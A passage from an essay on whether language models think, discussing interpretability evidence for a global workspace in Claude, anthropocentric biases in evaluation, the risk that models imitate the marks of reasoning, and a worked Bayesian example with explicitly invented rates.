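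Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the pattern for "spider" simply contained the number 8. They swapped the answers directly, and found that swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. In another experiment, with 90 questions, they split the model's whole internal pattern for each middle step into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the change from spreading into the part connected with words.

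A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the answers for China each time. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked only 76 times, or 101 times when it was made stronger. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, so the evidence for a general-purpose workspace is uneven.

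Some processing seemed not to use the workspace at all. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Results were similar across eight passages.

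Gurnee and colleagues also report structural signs of a workspace. It operates only in a middle band of layers, holds no more than about 25 concepts at a time, and has patterns that are unusually widely connected to the rest of the network. But the model has no obviously separate specialised processors like those in the theory. It handles each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last, whereas activity in a brain's workspace circulates in loops. In people, information is thought to enter the workspace in a sudden burst of activity, but whether anything similar happens in the model is unclear.

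These results bear on the argument about fixed weights, because "spider" was a temporary state that guided the answer even though nobody had typed the word and no change of weights had stored it. That is much of what we would expect of a short-lived belief. It doesn't show that the model inferred anything, because "spider" might lead to "eight" by association. The results for France are harder to explain by association, since the same swap led to different answers to different questions, though an associationist could say that each pair of cues has its own link to an answer.

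The pass and the failure show less about whether Claude thinks. Global workspace theory is about which information people are aware of, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious, and if they are right, something could think without a workspace. Nobody has shown that everything with a workspace thinks, either. The problem of grain also applies here, because Claude largely meets a description of what a workspace does but fails one that includes the brain's loops.

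Anthropic was also studying its own product. It invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had developed the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the report was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent repetition of the experiments.

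### When a failure misleads

Suppose somebody used the workspace as a test of thinking and a model failed. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two mistakes researchers could make when interpreting such results. Auxiliary oversight is failing to notice that something other than a lack of ability made a model do badly. Mechanistic chauvinism is deciding that a model's way of doing something isn't real competence because people do it differently.

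GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the first mistake. Its score on those unfamiliar games rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A researcher who had seen only the first score and set the pass mark at 90 per cent would have failed the model, even though it could pass when its reasoning was preserved. We wouldn't judge a person's skill at a game by erasing her notes between moves. But software that told the model the rules would have done part of the task for it, because the model was supposed to work them out.

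One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments shows how a researcher could make the second mistake. They gave Claude 11 short passages divided into lines of a certain width. When they asked it to continue a passage, it started new lines in about the right places, but the lens showed almost no numbers. Replacing any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties made no difference to where the lines ended. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and in one case the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

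A person who had to keep to 46 characters without seeing the page would probably count. Someone who thought counting was the only real way to do this would say that the model didn't keep track of the width while it was writing, although its line breaks show that it did. (Whether it was thinking about the width is another question. People don't usually think about the edge of the paper when they write a letter either.)

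Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticize the related habit of calling a language model "just" a next-word predictor or "just" a machine. They reply that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected their ancestors for having surviving descendants. The comparison illustrates that a simple goal can produce a complicated system. They add that developers now also train most models on human feedback and on rewards for following rules, so describing them only as next-word predictors is often inaccurate. This is a good answer to anyone who infers how a model works from its training goal, but it doesn't show what the training produced, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it does.

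An unfamiliar mechanism can still be a good reason to doubt that something thinks. Suppose three pupils multiply 48 by 52. The first uses long multiplication. The second notices that the numbers are 50 − 2 and 50 + 2, so the answer is 2,500 − 4, or 2,496. The third copies 2,496 from the back of the book. The second pupil's method may surprise the teacher, but it would also work for 47 times 53. The teacher objects to copying because the third pupil's answer doesn't depend on understanding the question. She can show this by changing a digit, which would leave that pupil unable to answer.

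A researcher who treats a machine's mechanism as evidence that it doesn't think should likewise say what thinking requires, show that the mechanism lacks it and, if possible, predict where the machine will fail. Claude's lack of loops would count against it if reasoning needed something that only loops could supply. Jahrens and Martinetz offer one possibility. Without feedback, the number of sequential steps a model can take in a single pass depends on its number of layers. This is a reason to expect trouble with long chains of silent reasoning, but it is a weaker objection to a model that writes out its reasoning, because each new word gives it another pass through the layers.

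### Copying the marks of thinking

A pass can mislead as well. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a "gaming problem" in tests for sentience, the capacity to feel. A model trained on human writing can reproduce the signs that people use to recognise sentience, whether or not it feels anything. The same problem affects tests for thinking. Novels, diaries and textbooks are full of people weighing options, noticing mistakes and changing their minds, so a model can learn from them to write "wait, that can't be right" at a suitable moment without having reconsidered anything. A crow that picks the right tool isn't open to this particular doubt, because it can't have learned the behaviour from written descriptions.

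Copying sentences word for word can't explain most of what language models do. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, asks what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. He argues that a model can merely copy an answer only when the question and answer appear together in its training text, and that not enough text exists to cover everything people ask. He adds that even choosing an existing passage to answer a new question takes some inference. But a model could still game a test without copying whole sentences, by learning what careful reasoning usually sounds like and reproducing the style.

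Researchers can make a test harder to pass by imitation if they score answers and ignore style. Imitating the tone of someone solving a problem is easy, but getting the right solution to a new problem by imitation is much harder. Researchers can also look inside the model. Claude's training text often mentions spiders and their eight legs, but it gives no instructions for arranging a network so that replacing "spider" with "ant" inside it changes the answer from eight to six. However, training could have produced this arrangement because it helps predict what people write. We would then still have to ask whether the model was thinking or had only learned a good way to imitate people who think.

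The fact that a language model learned from human text isn't evidence that it doesn't think. Hussain and colleagues point out that people write with purposes, so a model might predict their writing better by acquiring similar purposes. Rothschild argues that language makes reasoning about many subjects manageable because it leaves out most of the detail. The whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, which would hold little more than 30 seconds of very poor video. In his view, only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. Training on human text might therefore help to produce a machine that thinks, even though it would also help a non-thinking machine to imitate thought.

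### Putting numbers on the two verdicts

How much a result should change our minds depends on how often thinkers fail and how often non-thinkers pass. Nobody knows these rates for machines, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose we start with a 30 per cent chance that a system thinks. Many thinkers may be unfamiliar to us, so suppose that half of thinkers fail the test and that 95 per cent of non-thinkers fail it.

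Imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 300 think and 700 don't. If 150 thinkers and 665 non-thinkers fail the test, then 150 of the 815 systems that fail are thinkers, or about 18 per cent. The other 150 thinkers and 35 non-thinkers pass, so 150 of the 185 systems that pass are thinkers, or about 81 per cent.

The table shows what happens if we change one rate at a time:

| Invented rates | Chance that it thinks after a failure | Chance that it thinks after a pass |
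|---|---|---|
| Half of thinkers fail, 5% of non-thinkers pass | 18% | 81% |
| 10% of thinkers fail, 5% of non-thinkers pass | 4% | 89% |
| Half of thinkers fail, 40% of non-thinkers pass by copying | 26% | 35% |

A failure is strong evidence in the second row because thinkers rarely fail there. To treat a language model's failure as similarly strong evidence, a researcher needs some reason to believe that an unfamiliar kind of thinker would usually pass. Tests on crows and apes can't provide that reason if a thinking machine might work very differently. But she can provide some by removing obstacles unrelated to thinking, such as software that discards a model's notes, and by dropping requirements that only reflect how people or other animals do things.

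Copying mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. In the third row, 150 thinkers and 280 non-thinkers pass, so a pass raises the chance that a system is a thinker only from 30 to 35 per cent. A failure is also slightly weaker evidence against thinking than in the first row, because fewer non-thinkers fail. At these rates, the test is hardly worth running. To make a pass stronger evidence, researchers need problems that non-thinkers can't solve by imitation. Making the test harder won't help if thinkers start to fail it just as often.
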